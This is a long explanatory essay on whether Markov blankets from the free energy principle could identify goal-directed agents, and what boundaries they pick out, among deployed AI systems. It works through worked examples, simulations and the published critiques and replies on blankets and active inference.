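# Can Markov blankets identify goal-directed agents among deployed AI systems?

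## What a Markov blanket is, and what a test for agents must deliver

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for probabilistic networks, where a statistician estimating one variable can ignore everything outside its blanket. Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used blankets in their work on the free energy principle, a theory of how organisms and other lasting things hold together. They treat the blanket as the boundary between a thing and its surroundings, and use it to help explain why the thing appears to perceive and act.

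Markov blankets might therefore help with a practical problem. Companies now deploy AI systems that write and run code, browse the web and send messages with little supervision, but there is no agreed way to tell which of these systems pursue goals. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and instead uses a loose combination of properties, one of which is that the system "acts as if in the pursuit of a particular objective". A mathematical criterion that identified both an agent's boundary and its goal would be much firmer.

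### Conditional independence and the blanket of a node

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one changes nothing about the probabilities of the other. Conditional independence is the same relation with a third variable already known. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, for all their values,

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

Suppose the air outside a control box has a temperature E, either hot or cold. A sensor S on the box reads hot or cold and matches E with probability 0.9. Inside the box, a controller M is on with probability 0.8 when the sensor reads hot and 0.2 when it reads cold.

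Someone who knows only the air temperature can predict the controller's state fairly well. When the air is hot, the controller is on with probability 0.74, because either a correct reading gets through (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or two errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). When the air is cold, the probability is 0.26. Once the observer sees the sensor, knowing the temperature no longer improves the prediction. If the sensor reads hot, the controller is on with probability 0.8, whether the air is hot or the sensor is wrong. The same holds in the other direction. If hot and cold air are equally common, seeing the controller on raises the probability of hot air from 0.5 to 0.74, but for an observer who already has a hot reading, that probability stays at 0.9 whether the controller is on or off.

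A Bayesian network draws such relations as arrows, here E → S → M, and allows no loops. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe the three patterns that determine which variables in such a network are independent. In a chain like this one, knowing the middle variable makes the two ends independent. In a fork, where one cause has two effects, knowing the cause makes the effects independent. Where two causes share one effect, the causes start out independent but become dependent once the observer knows the effect.

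This reversal is why a node's blanket includes its co-parents, meaning the other parents of its children. The rest of the blanket is the node's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its children (those it has arrows to). Suppose the box also has a warning lamp, which lights when the controller is on or when somebody presses a test button, and suppose somebody is pressing the button one time in ten. The sensor reads hot, so the controller is on with probability 0.8. Seeing the lamp lit raises that to about 0.98. Learning that somebody has pressed the button brings it back to 0.8, because the button alone would light the lamp. The button and the controller don't influence each other, but once the lamp has been observed, the button carries information about the controller. The controller's blanket is therefore the sensor, the lamp and the button.

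Bruineberg and colleagues draw a larger example with twenty variables, in which one node has a blanket of six: two parents, two children and two co-parents. An algorithm that estimates this node can average over those six and ignore the rest. This reduces computation, which is much of the reason the concept is useful in statistics. The blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes in the diagram. If the controller has a second thermometer that the modeller left out, the sensor no longer separates the controller from the air, and the supposed blanket is incomplete.

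### Inside, outside, senses and actions

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) extended the idea from a node in a diagram to a living thing. He divided a system and its world into four groups of states. External states are those of the surroundings, and internal states are those of the system itself. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In his example of a cell, the sensory states are the surface of the membrane, and the active states are the actin filaments beneath it, which move the cell.

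Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, state the partition as a rule about what may influence what. Write η for external, s for sensory, a for active and μ for internal states. Then, apart from random noise:

- the changes in η and in s depend only on η, s and a;
- the changes in a and in μ depend only on s, a and μ.

The equations for external and sensory states don't include internal states, and the equations for active and internal states don't include external states. The control box fits this scheme once it is connected to a cooler. The air is external, the sensor is sensory, the controller is internal and the cooler is active. The cooler changes the air that the sensor reads next, so the arrows now form a cycle, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. Modellers avoid the cycle by giving every variable a time stamp, so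 that the cooler at noon affects the air a minute later.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two readings of Markov blankets. On the instrumental reading, a blanket (a "Pearl blanket") is a property of a model and a tool for inference. On the realist reading, a blanket (a "Friston blanket") is, or closely approximates, a real boundary of the system being modelled.

### Free energy, and goals as expectations

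Variational free energy is a quantity from statistics, distinct from the free energy of thermodynamics. Let y be an observation and x its hidden causes. A model p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and q(x) is the current estimate of the causes. With angle brackets for an average taken under q, the free energy is

F = ⟨ln q(x) − ln p(x, y)⟩ = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y)

The last term, −ln p(y), is the surprisal, a measure of how improbable the observation is under the model. The KL term measures how far the estimate is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal. The bound is useful because computing the surprisal directly means summing over every possible cause, which is often infeasible.

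For the control box, take a model in which hot and cold air are equally likely and the sensor is right nine times in ten. A hot reading then has probability 0.5 and a surprisal of 0.69. If the estimated probability of hot air stays at 0.5 after the reading, F is 1.20. Raising the estimate to 0.9 reduces F to 0.69, the lowest value any estimate can give. Active inference describes perception as this kind of adjustment.

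Now suppose the designer sets the model's probability of a cold reading to 0.99. A cold reading then has a surprisal of 0.01 and a hot one a surprisal of 4.6. While the reading stays hot, changing the estimate cannot bring F below 4.6, but running the cooler can, because it changes the reading. Active inference treats perception and action as two ways of making observations fit a model's predictions. In this framework, a goal is a prior over observations so strong that when observations contradict it, the system acts to change them.

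Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, built a small simulation that works this way. An agent starts on a line at a point where the temperature is 20, and the temperature falls with distance from a heat source. The agent's internal model contains a desired temperature of 4 and predicts that the temperature will drift there by itself, which is false in the simulated world. For the first 25 units of time the agent cannot move. Its model and its senses carry equal weight, so its estimate settles between the sensed temperature and the desired one. Once it can move, it travels away from the source until its sensor reads 4. When Buckley and colleagues gave the senses far more weight than the model, the motionless agent's estimate followed the true temperature, so an expectation has to be strong relative to the evidence before it can act as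 a goal. The simulation has no reward function, and the agent's goal is a constant that the programmers put in its model.

More elaborate agents plan ahead. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the agent "preference priors" over future states and has it compare possible sequences of actions. A sequence scores badly if the states it is expected to lead to are far from the preferred ones, or if the observations it would produce reveal little about the state of the world. The second penalty makes the agent look around before it commits itself, so a robot footballer that cannot see the ball would first move to where it can.

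### The free energy principle and its assumptions

The free energy principle is a much broader claim. Many theories in biology start from what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues turn the question round and ask: "if things exist, what must they do?" Their answer is that systems which keep a blanket over time behave as if they minimise variational free energy. De Vries sets out the three assumptions behind it:

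1. Random dynamics. The state of the system and its world changes according to a fixed rule plus random noise, ẋ = f(x) + ω.
2. A steady state. The probabilities of the various states no longer change, although the states themselves do. The temperature of a cooled room wanders all day, but the share of time it spends at each temperature stays the same from week to week.
3. A Markov blanket. The states divide into the four groups above, with internal and external states independent given the sensory and active ones.

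The argument is then that noise tends to scatter a system over all its possible states. If the probabilities of those states stay constant, the fixed rule must push the system back towards the states it usually occupies (it may also move the system among equally probable states). The blanket ensures that the push on internal and active states depends only on sensory, active and internal states. So internal and active states move, on average, towards conditions that are probable for the system, which amounts to reducing surprisal.

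To describe this motion as inference, the theorist treats each internal state as encoding an estimate q of the external states. The same motion then counts as a descent on free energy. De Vries points out that the dynamics do not force this step; the theorist adds it as an interpretation. Pearson (2026) makes a related point in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, a study in which a candidate boundary around simulated chemical spots failed to separate inside from outside. The inferential reading requires not only a blanket but also a smooth correspondence between the average internal state and the average external state, given the blanket.

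Friston and colleagues write that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which by itself is not enough to work out how to throw a ball. A falsifiable theory requires a specific model of a specific system. They also show that one part of the argument does not depend on the steady state. If the rule about what influences what holds, the whole histories of the inside and the outside are independent given the history of the blanket and the starting point.

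Active inference therefore has two uses that are easy to confuse. As a way to build agents, it starts from probability theory. The designer writes the model and the preferences into the code, so there is little question whether the resulting agent has a goal. It is less clear how well such agents work, and de Vries calls the engineering case largely unvalidated outside small experiments. As a theory of what agents are, active inference starts from physics and is applied to systems that nobody designed along these lines. Success in building agents is no evidence for the theory. Developers of language models train them to predict text and then to raise a reward, and never write in a constant like Buckley's desired temperature. To learn anything about the goals of these systems from active inference, we would have to use it as a theory of agents and recover the goals from the systems themselves.

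### Four demands on a test

A test for agents has to exclude most things. Friston argued in 2013 that blankets are almost inevitable wherever things interact only over short distances, and that his criteria for lifelike organisation apply to almost all real systems that settle into stable long-run averages. One exception he named is a candle flame, because the moving gas destroys its pattern almost as soon as it forms. But if nearly everything else has a blanket, an auditor learns very little from finding one around a chatbot, and the test needs a further criterion to pick out agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses blankets within a general theory of agency, expressly makes no claim that any system with a blanket is alive, autonomous or an agent.

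A test must also pick one boundary, or give a rule for choosing among several. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. A learning program built on a neural network raises the same problem, since the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator or only the last few layers. Active inference adds more candidates, because under suitable conditions a team of agents is itself an agent, as de Vries shows with his robot footballers. For agents built on language models, *Position* (2025) requires clear criteria for what is part of the agent, and a causal distinction between the agent and its environment. Without these, an auditor would not know whether to examine a model's weights or the software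 around it.

A test must also identify the system's goal. Abel and colleagues observe that any system with outputs can be described as goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The free energy principle has a similar problem, because if the steady state supplies the prior, whatever a system does most of the time counts as what it prefers. The goal a test identifies should let us predict what happens when something pushes the system off course, as a desired temperature of 4 lets us predict where Buckley's agent will go from a new starting point.

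Finally, the test must work without anyone labelling the agent beforehand. In the control box, the partition followed the names "sensor" and "controller", which were already assigned. Abel and colleagues report a similar difficulty with Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents in causal diagrams, which can find an agent under one reasonable choice of variables and none under another. They also argue that every judgement of agency depends on a frame that the observer picks arbitrarily, covering the boundary, the source of action, the goal and what counts as adapting to inputs. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they suggest a way to avoid this arbitrariness, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. Choosing a frame that way would be enough for this test. The test may require an auditor to choose which variables to record, as long as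 that choice does not already determine which of them make up the agent.

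## Simulated particles and the first search for a blanket

In *Life as we know it*, Friston also tried to find a blanket in a system with no organism built into it. He simulated what he called a primordial soup, recorded which particles affected which, and used this record to divide the particles into an inside, an outside and a boundary. The procedure doesn't require anyone to label the agent beforehand, so it is a natural model for searching for agents among AI systems.

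### The soup and the search

The soup contains 128 particles. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaotic motion. Particles that come very close repel each other strongly, and a weaker force draws them together if their electrochemical states are synchronised. Friction slows them down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them from drifting away. Each particle's electrochemical states also respond to the average state of the particles within a distance of one. Friston made a random third of the particles "closed", so that they could not affect the electrochemical states of others but still exerted mechanical forces.

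He ran the soup for 2048 simulated seconds, with random noise, in steps of 1/512 of a second. The particles flew apart, fell back towards the centre and eventually settled into a gentle jostling. He then looked for the blanket in four steps:

1. Build a matrix A of who affects whom. Two particles count as linked if they were coupled on at least one occasion in the last 256 seconds. A closed particle has no outgoing links.
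2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. The first two terms pick out each particle's children and parents, and the third picks out its co-parents, because AᵀA counts the effects that two particles share.
3. Give every particle a score from the principal eigenvector of B. A particle scores highly if B links it to other particles that score highly. The eight highest scorers are the internal particles.
4. Take every other particle that B links to those eight. These form the blanket. The ones that external particles influence are sensory, and the rest are active.

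This left 82 particles outside and 38 in the blanket. The eight internal particles lay close together with the blanket around them, and the active particles supported the sensory ones from beneath. Friston compared the arrangement to a cell whose skeleton holds up its membrane.

He then used the electrochemical activity of the internal particles to predict the movements of each external one. For five of the 82 external particles, the match was better than the best match he got after reversing the external record in time (he reported p = 0.00052). The best-predicted particle was the farthest away. He also stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, most dramatically when he blocked the internal particles' influence.

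Neither result tests the blanket. The first shows that inside and outside are statistically dependent, but Friston did not check whether the dependence disappears once the blanket's states are known. The second shows that the cluster cannot hold together without its internal signalling, as expected when the attraction between particles depends on whether they are synchronised.

### Choices made by hand

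Friston's procedure doesn't need a label for the agent, but the modeller still has to make several decisions. The most obvious is how many internal particles there are. Friston set the number to eight, and with twenty he would have found a larger organism in the same simulation. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight particles out of 128. Friston used the eigenvector to select one of them, but a different rule could select another. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which presents a later detection algorithm, points out that the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components.

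The matrix also depends on which forces it includes. A closed particle still pushes its neighbours, but its column in the matrix is zero. Being within a distance of one is mutual, so every one-way link involves a closed particle. The division of the blanket into senses and actions therefore depends on the random third of the particles that Friston had switched off.

The last 256 seconds contain 131,072 steps, and a single contact in any of them counts as much as constant contact. A shorter window would give a sparser matrix and probably a smaller blanket. Friston also chose when to stop and which parameters to use, picking ones under which the soup settles down. With other values, it behaves like a gas, freezes into something like a crystal or never settles.

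Friston acknowledged that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. He conjectured that the blankets of living things might be the ones with the lowest entropy, meaning that their states vary least, but added that low entropy could not be enough to identify them because a petrified stone has low entropy too.

These choices would matter less if the resulting boundary did what a blanket is supposed to do. But the rule in step 2 comes from Bayesian networks, which allow no loops, and the soup is full of them. Whether the rule still works there became the subject of a long mathematical dispute. (Bruineberg and colleagues have a separate complaint, that the theory confuses a property of a model with a boundary in the world.)

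### A missing link does not guarantee a blanket

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed that the literature had been using two definitions of a blanket. The first rules out direct influence between internal and external states. The second requires those states to be statistically independent in the steady state, given the sensory and active states. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

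The smallest illustration has three variables in a row. The external state η drifts at random around zero, the sensory state s drifts towards η, and the internal state μ drifts towards s:

dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁
ds = (η − s) dt + √2 dW₂
dμ = (s − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

The dW terms are independent random noise. In matrix form this is dx = −Ax dt + √2 dW, with

A = [[1, 0, 0], [−1, 1, 0], [0, −1, 1]]

The zeros in the first row's last place and the last row's first place mean that η and μ have no direct link. The system settles into a steady state in which the variables are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance matrix Σ solves AΣ + ΣAᵀ = 2I. The solution is

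Σ = [[1, 1/2, 1/4], [1/2, 3/2, 7/8], [1/4, 7/8, 15/8]]

For Gaussian variables, the covariance of the two ends given the middle is

Cov(η, μ | s) = Σ₁₃ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₃/Σ₂₂ = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24

If s were a blanket, this would be zero. It isn't, because the internal state μ has a memory. It follows past values of the sensor, which carry information about the outside that the present value lacks. If μ is high while the sensor reads zero, the sensor has probably been falling, which happens when η is below it. So a high μ suggests a low η, which explains the minus sign. The control box used earlier to introduce Markov blankets had no memory, and its sensor did separate the controller from the air.

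The leak here is small. The correlation between inside and outside is 0.18 before the sensor is known and −0.04 afterwards, and halving the strength of both links cuts the covariance by a factor of twelve. The leak is larger if only the outside world is noisy, and the sensor and the internal state follow their equations exactly. The correlation is then 0.41 before the sensor is known and −0.58 afterwards, so knowing the sensor makes inside and outside more dependent.

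Now let influence run equally in both directions, at half strength so that the system stays stable:

A = [[1, −1/2, 0], [−1/2, 1, −1/2], [0, −1/2, 1]]

The covariance matrix is now the inverse of A, which gives Cov(η, μ | s) = 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0, so the sensor is an exact blanket.

The difference lies in how the system moves through its states. Besides pushing back against the noise, its average motion may circulate among states of equal probability, which physicists call solenoidal flow. For a linear system with equal noise on every variable, scaled as here, the two combine as

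A = (I − Q)H

where H is the inverse of the covariance matrix and Q describes the circulation. In a Gaussian system, a zero in H means that two variables are independent given all the others. If there is no circulation, then Q is zero and H equals A, so every missing link becomes a conditional independence. One-way influence makes A asymmetric, which makes Q nonzero, and the zeros in A need not reappear in H.

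Biehl and colleagues used a system with four variables, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active states in active inference. It exactly obeys the rule that internal and external states do not influence each other directly, yet these states keep a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active states are known. The researchers also built a system with the opposite failure, in which internal and external states affect each other directly but are independent given the sensory and active states.

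### The reply, and the conditions it added

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) conceded that the first observation "is generally true". They replied that the principle covers only systems that meet both definitions, a restriction that earlier versions had not made explicit. They then gave sufficient conditions for a blanket, mainly that no circulation couples internal and active states to sensory and external ones. On this view, the counterexamples were never within the theory's intended scope. They also wrote that the usual rule about parents, children and co-parents cannot be applied directly to a system's dynamics, which removes the justification for using the rule in the 2013 search.

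Biehl and colleagues also objected to the step from a blanket to inference. In his original proof, Friston concluded that the internal states must encode the correct Bayesian estimate. Biehl and colleagues showed that the encoded estimate can differ from the correct one by any amount, even when the motion fits the free-energy equations. Friston and his co-authors replied that a constant gap does no harm, because it doesn't change the slope of the free energy, which governs the motion. But they accepted that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

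In their version, the estimate belongs to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues had already pointed out that such an average depends only on the blanket, so an auditor could calculate it without looking inside. If the blanket is real, the actual internal states add no information about the present surroundings beyond what the blanket provides.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examined how often linear systems meet the added conditions. When the links between variables are weak and terms involving products of two links are small enough to ignore, the blanket holds. Including those terms generally reveals a dependence between inside and outside, unless the parameters happen to cancel it or the links follow special patterns such as a one-way circle. With stronger links, only fully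 symmetric coupling reliably produced a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues considered this arrangement unlikely in a living thing, which takes in energy and matter from its surroundings and has to treat inside and outside differently.

Aguilera and colleagues also questioned what we could learn from the theory about a system that does have a blanket. The free-energy account describes the average motion for a given blanket state, but this average ignores the path the system took to get there. In one of their examples, a two-variable system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it. This is a serious problem for a method meant to identify goals, because anyone who inferred the system's preferred state from the average would get the direction wrong.

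One response was that linear systems are too simple. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* had examined two chaotic Lorenz systems joined through one variable each, and found a blanket after approximating their behaviour with a Gaussian distribution. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, simulated ten million trajectories of a coupled pair without that approximation and found that inside and outside remained dependent. They also studied networks of six on-off units, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Networks with symmetric links had perfect blankets, but in those with asymmetric links inside and outside were still dependent, and the dependence grew as the networks moved further from equilibrium.

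Six variables is very few, and defenders of the theory hope that larger systems will have blankets. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that missing links do not guarantee a blanket. They showed that, under the usual restrictions on circulation, missing links produce one in a Gaussian steady state exactly when the product of two matrices is zero. One matrix describes the circulation between external and sensory states, and the other describes the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states. If each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, both matrices are mostly zeros, and in a large system their nonzero entries will rarely be multiplied together. Heins and Da Costa left open whether interactions in real systems are this local.

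*On Bayesian mechanics* goes further, reporting that for a very broad class of systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket tends to one as the system grows. It concludes that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". This would preserve the theory's generality, but it would make the presence of a blanket a poor test for agents, because such a test has to exclude most things.

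A large system with local interactions can still lack a blanket where an observer would expect one. Pearson's chemical spots grow, compete and divide on a grid of about a million points, and chemicals spread only between neighbouring points. He took the flow of chemicals across each spot's edge as the blanket. Over about 96,000 observations, taking this flow into account raised the dependence between inside and outside by 73%, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a unit of information). The flow is a shared effect of the concentrations inside and outside, like the warning lamp that made the test button informative about the controller.

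Conditioning on the chemical concentrations at the edge did better and removed about a fifth of the dependence. Conditioning on a band of the surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's radius worked. Pearson notes that any short-range field would give this result, and that it is not evidence of inference. He measured only average concentrations inside and outside, so some other division of the full system might also work, but the spot's visible edge was the wrong boundary.

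### Blankets over histories

In the three-variable chain, the sensor s failed as a blanket because the internal state μ also depended on earlier readings. Conditioning on the whole record of s fixes this, even though influence runs only one way along the chain. Given that record, μ depends only on its own starting point and noise, which carry no further information about η. So μ and η are independent, and the leak of −1/24 disappears.

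*Embracing sensorimotor history* (Virgo, Rosas and Biehl, 2022) argues that, in general, there is little reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the sensory and active states at a single moment, and often good reason to expect them not to be. Given the history of those sensory and active states, independence follows under mild assumptions. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepts that much of the critics' mathematics is correct and conjectures that a version of the principle based on whole paths would restore its explanatory power. Moving to histories is a real change to the theory, because the blanket Friston described in 2013 was a set of particles surrounding others in space, whereas a blanket over histories is a record of everything that has passed between inside and outside.

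A record can grow without limit, but much of it is usually redundant. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built blankets from past trajectories using an idea from the study of prediction. Two pasts count as the same if they give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. Grouping pasts this way gives the coarsest summary that loses no predictive power. For instance, a controller that responds to a running average of temperatures may not need the thousand readings used to compute it.

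The change matters for software because influence in a program mostly runs one way. A sensor writes a number into memory, for example, but the memory does not affect the sensor. Symmetric coupling, the condition that reliably gives a blanket at an instant, is therefore rare. Programs also store what they receive, and most of their steps involve no randomness, so they are closer to the noise-free version of the chain, where knowing the present reading increased the dependence between inside and outside.

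If the control box keeps a running average, its reading at noon does not separate the controller from the air, because the average reflects the morning's temperatures, which also help predict the temperature at noon. A log of all the readings does separate them. If the controller also runs the cooler, the log must include what the cooler did, because the controller's random choices affect the air through the cooler. If the program can read a clock or a shared file that the log omits, the controller and the air may not be independent given the log.

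With a complete log, an engineer can be nearly certain that a blanket exists without doing any statistics. But this works at any interface in the software, so the engineer chooses the boundary by deciding what to log. Logging everything that enters and leaves one subroutine gives a blanket around that subroutine, and logging all the traffic of the whole machine gives one around the machine.

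## The knee-jerk reflex and the two readings of a blanket

An engineer who obtains a blanket by logging all the traffic at an interface has already chosen the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that everyone who uses a Markov blanket to find an agent makes a similar choice, and that the mathematics alone cannot determine the boundary. Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Nobody disputes the boundary between patient and doctor, so we can check whether the blanket matches it.

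### The hammer in the patient's blanket

When a doctor taps the tendon at the knee with a small hammer, the blow stretches the thigh muscle. A nerve carries a signal from the muscle to motor neurons in the spinal cord, these make the muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by way of a command from the brain to the same spinal neurons. Or somebody else can kick the leg, which moves it without any help from the neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues draw this as a Bayesian network with seven variables:

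- doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons
- patient's intention → cortical command → spinal neurons
- spinal neurons → movement ← outside kick

Suppose we are looking for the patient and start with the cortical command as the internal state. Its parent is the patient's intention, and its child is spinal neuron activity. The hammer also affects that activity, so it is a co-parent and belongs to the blanket. The doctor's intention, the movement and the outside kick are external.

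We can't leave the hammer out of the blanket. It works like the test button on the control box. Once we know that the neurons have fired, learning whether the hammer landed changes the probability that the brain sent a command. The doctor's intention is evidence about the hammer, so it is also evidence about the patient's brain. Only a blanket that includes the hammer makes the doctor's intention and the patient's brain independent.

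Friston's 2013 rule divides a blanket into sensory states, which have external parents, and active states, which don't. The hammer's parent is the doctor's intention, which is external, so the rule makes the hammer one of the patient's sensory states. In an earlier version of their paper, Bruineberg and colleagues instead described the rule as classing the parents of internal states as sensory, and the children and co-parents of internal states as active. That would make the doctor's hammer one of the patient's active states. They also list several papers that divide the blanket into senses and actions without including co-parents. Leaving out co-parents puts the hammer outside the patient, but the remaining states no longer form a Markov blanket.

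The cortical command may have been the wrong place to start. The table shows the results of starting elsewhere. Bruineberg and colleagues work through the first two, and the others follow by the same rule.

| Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | Doctor's intention, movement, outside kick |
| Spinal neurons | Cortical command, hammer, movement, outside kick | Both intentions |
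| Patient's intention, cortical command, spinal neurons | Hammer, movement, outside kick | Doctor's intention |
| Patient's intention, cortical command, spinal neurons, movement | Hammer, outside kick | Doctor's intention |

If the internal states are the spinal neurons, the patient's own intention is external. Another person's kick has no external parent, so Friston's rule classifies it as one of the patient's active states. Even if everything that belongs to the patient is internal, the blanket consists of the doctor's hammer and the other person's kick.

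Active inference also describes internal states as encoding estimates of external states. If the spinal neurons are internal, then by this description they infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether they do, and remark that this "would be a highly unusual kind of agent".

Nothing in the network favours one row of the table over another. A blanket exists only relative to the variable or variables the modeller has already called internal. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with their twenty-variable diagram, where choosing a neighbouring node as internal produces a different blanket. Two of the twenty variables stand for observations, and both choices leave them among the external states. So a blanket's "sensory" states need not be what anyone observes.

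The network also doesn't distinguish the patient's causes from the doctor's. The chain from the doctor's intention through the hammer to the spinal neurons has the same structure as the chain from the patient's intention through the cortical command, so swapping the labels "doctor" and "patient", and "hammer" and "command", would give the same diagram. No rule based only on the arrows could identify which chain belongs to the person whose leg it is. Similarly, if a program and a human colleague both edit one file, what the colleague types is a co-parent of what the program writes.

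A defender might object that the rule about parents, children and co-parents doesn't carry over directly to systems that change over time, and Friston and his co-authors have since accepted this. But even with this correction, the hammer is still part of the blanket. If the cortical command is internal, the spinal neurons it drives must be active or internal, because internal states may directly affect only those two kinds. External states may not directly affect either kind, and the hammer also drives these neurons, so it can't be external. The doctor's intention is external and moves the hammer, so the hammer must be a sensory state.

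### Changing the grain of the model

A more natural objection is that the network is too crude, because the hammer affects the spinal neurons only indirectly, by stretching a muscle that sends them a signal. If we add this signal as a variable between the hammer and the neurons, and keep the same internal states, the signal replaces the hammer in all four blankets in the table.

That is a much better boundary for a patient, but we got it by changing the model. It also depends on treating the signal as part of the boundary. The signal travels along the patient's own nerve, so we might prefer to call it internal, which would put its parent, the hammer, back in the blanket. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding variables. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson's observation that there is always a cause closer to the brain. If only the closest cause counts as sensory,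 the patient senses nothing but the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate of a nerve cell.

In practice, researchers choose between networks by model selection, which scores each model on how well it fits the data and subtracts a penalty for complexity. The result can depend on how much data they have. Suppose that every variable has two values, and that a blow also affects the neurons faintly by a route that bypasses the recorded signal. An extra arrow from the hammer to the neurons would then improve the fit but add four parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common scoring rule, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, so the penalty for all four is about 14 with 1,000 recordings and 18 with 10,000. If the arrow improves the log-likelihood by 0.005 per recording, the total improvement is 5 with 1,000 recordings and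 50 with 10,000. For the same patient, the cortical command's blanket therefore excludes the hammer after 1,000 taps and includes it after 10,000.

A realist can fairly answer that the larger sample has come closer to the truth about the arrows, but a larger sample doesn't help with the choice of variables. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that nobody can model the firing of individual neurons from fMRI scans, which measure brain activity only in small blocks called voxels. More scans of the same kind will never supply the finer variables. A researcher with electrodes would draw a different network of the same brain and find different blankets in it.

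The hammer itself is a fairly small problem, since adding one more variable can remove it. The bigger problem is that we knew to add that variable only because we already knew that the hammer is not part of the patient.

### Inference with a model and inference within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues think the confusion arises because two research projects share a vocabulary. In the first, which they call "inference with a model", somebody uses a model to estimate the hidden causes of their data. This may be a scientist, or an animal estimating the state of its surroundings.

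Neuroscientists often combine the two. In one study that Bruineberg and colleagues describe, Parr and co-authors recorded people's eye movements and the magnetic fields of their brains to find out how the brain directs gaze. They compared several models that the brain might be using and scored each on how well it predicted both kinds of data, with a penalty for complexity. Markov blankets can appear in the scientist's model or in the brain's. In either case, they show which variables matter for an estimate, not where the person ends. Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to this work and consider it one of the strongest applications of the free energy principle.

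The second project is "inference within a model". The theorist draws the agent and its surroundings in a single network and asks under what conditions one part of the network comes to infer the states of another. Friston's 2013 simulation belongs to this project. The internal states, rather than an outside scientist, are supposed to do the inferring, and the blanket becomes the physical boundary between the agent and what it infers. If this worked, it could settle where agents begin and end, but someone would still have to show that the world divides up in the same way as the network. Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the markings on a map. Some markings, such as rivers, stand for things in the landscape, while others, such as contour lines, only help us read the map. Blankets were originally an aid of the second kind, but many authors now treat them as real boundaries in the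 world.

Bruineberg and colleagues find single papers that shift between treating a blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as a real boundary. Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that the boundary of an organism "can be described as a Markov blanket", which an instrumentalist could accept. On the next page they wrote that a system's very existence depends on conserving this boundary. In 2019, Ramstead and co-authors said that they were "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the same paper later speaks of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", but if researchers can place a blanket wherever they like, the system did not carve it out.

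The realist reading has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form holds that the world literally is a network of systems with blankets inside blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues regard this as a respectable metaphysical position, but it would be an assumption of the theory, not a finding. The weaker form holds that blankets represent real boundaries without being identical to them. This requires a reason to prefer one network over all the others that fit, and anyone who has such a reason has already mostly located the boundary.

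Some realists add that the system inside the blanket must also minimise free energy. But two of the four authors had earlier shown, with a colleague, that a Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, can meet this condition. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that researchers must either keep the modest statistical concept, from which nothing follows about what agents are, or defend the extra premises needed to treat a blanket as a real boundary.

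### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries. One commentator replied that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, a mathematical object that appears in both static networks and moving systems. The commentator compared it to the number 1, which is the same object whether we treat it as a natural number or a real number, although it has different properties in the two settings. On this view, the free energy principle is part of physics, and an instrumentalist can accept it.

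This seems right about the definition, since conditional independence means the same thing in both settings. But it doesn't help with the knee-jerk reflex, where a single definition gives four different blankets. And if an instrumentalist can accept everything in the theory, the theory doesn't show that the boundaries are real.

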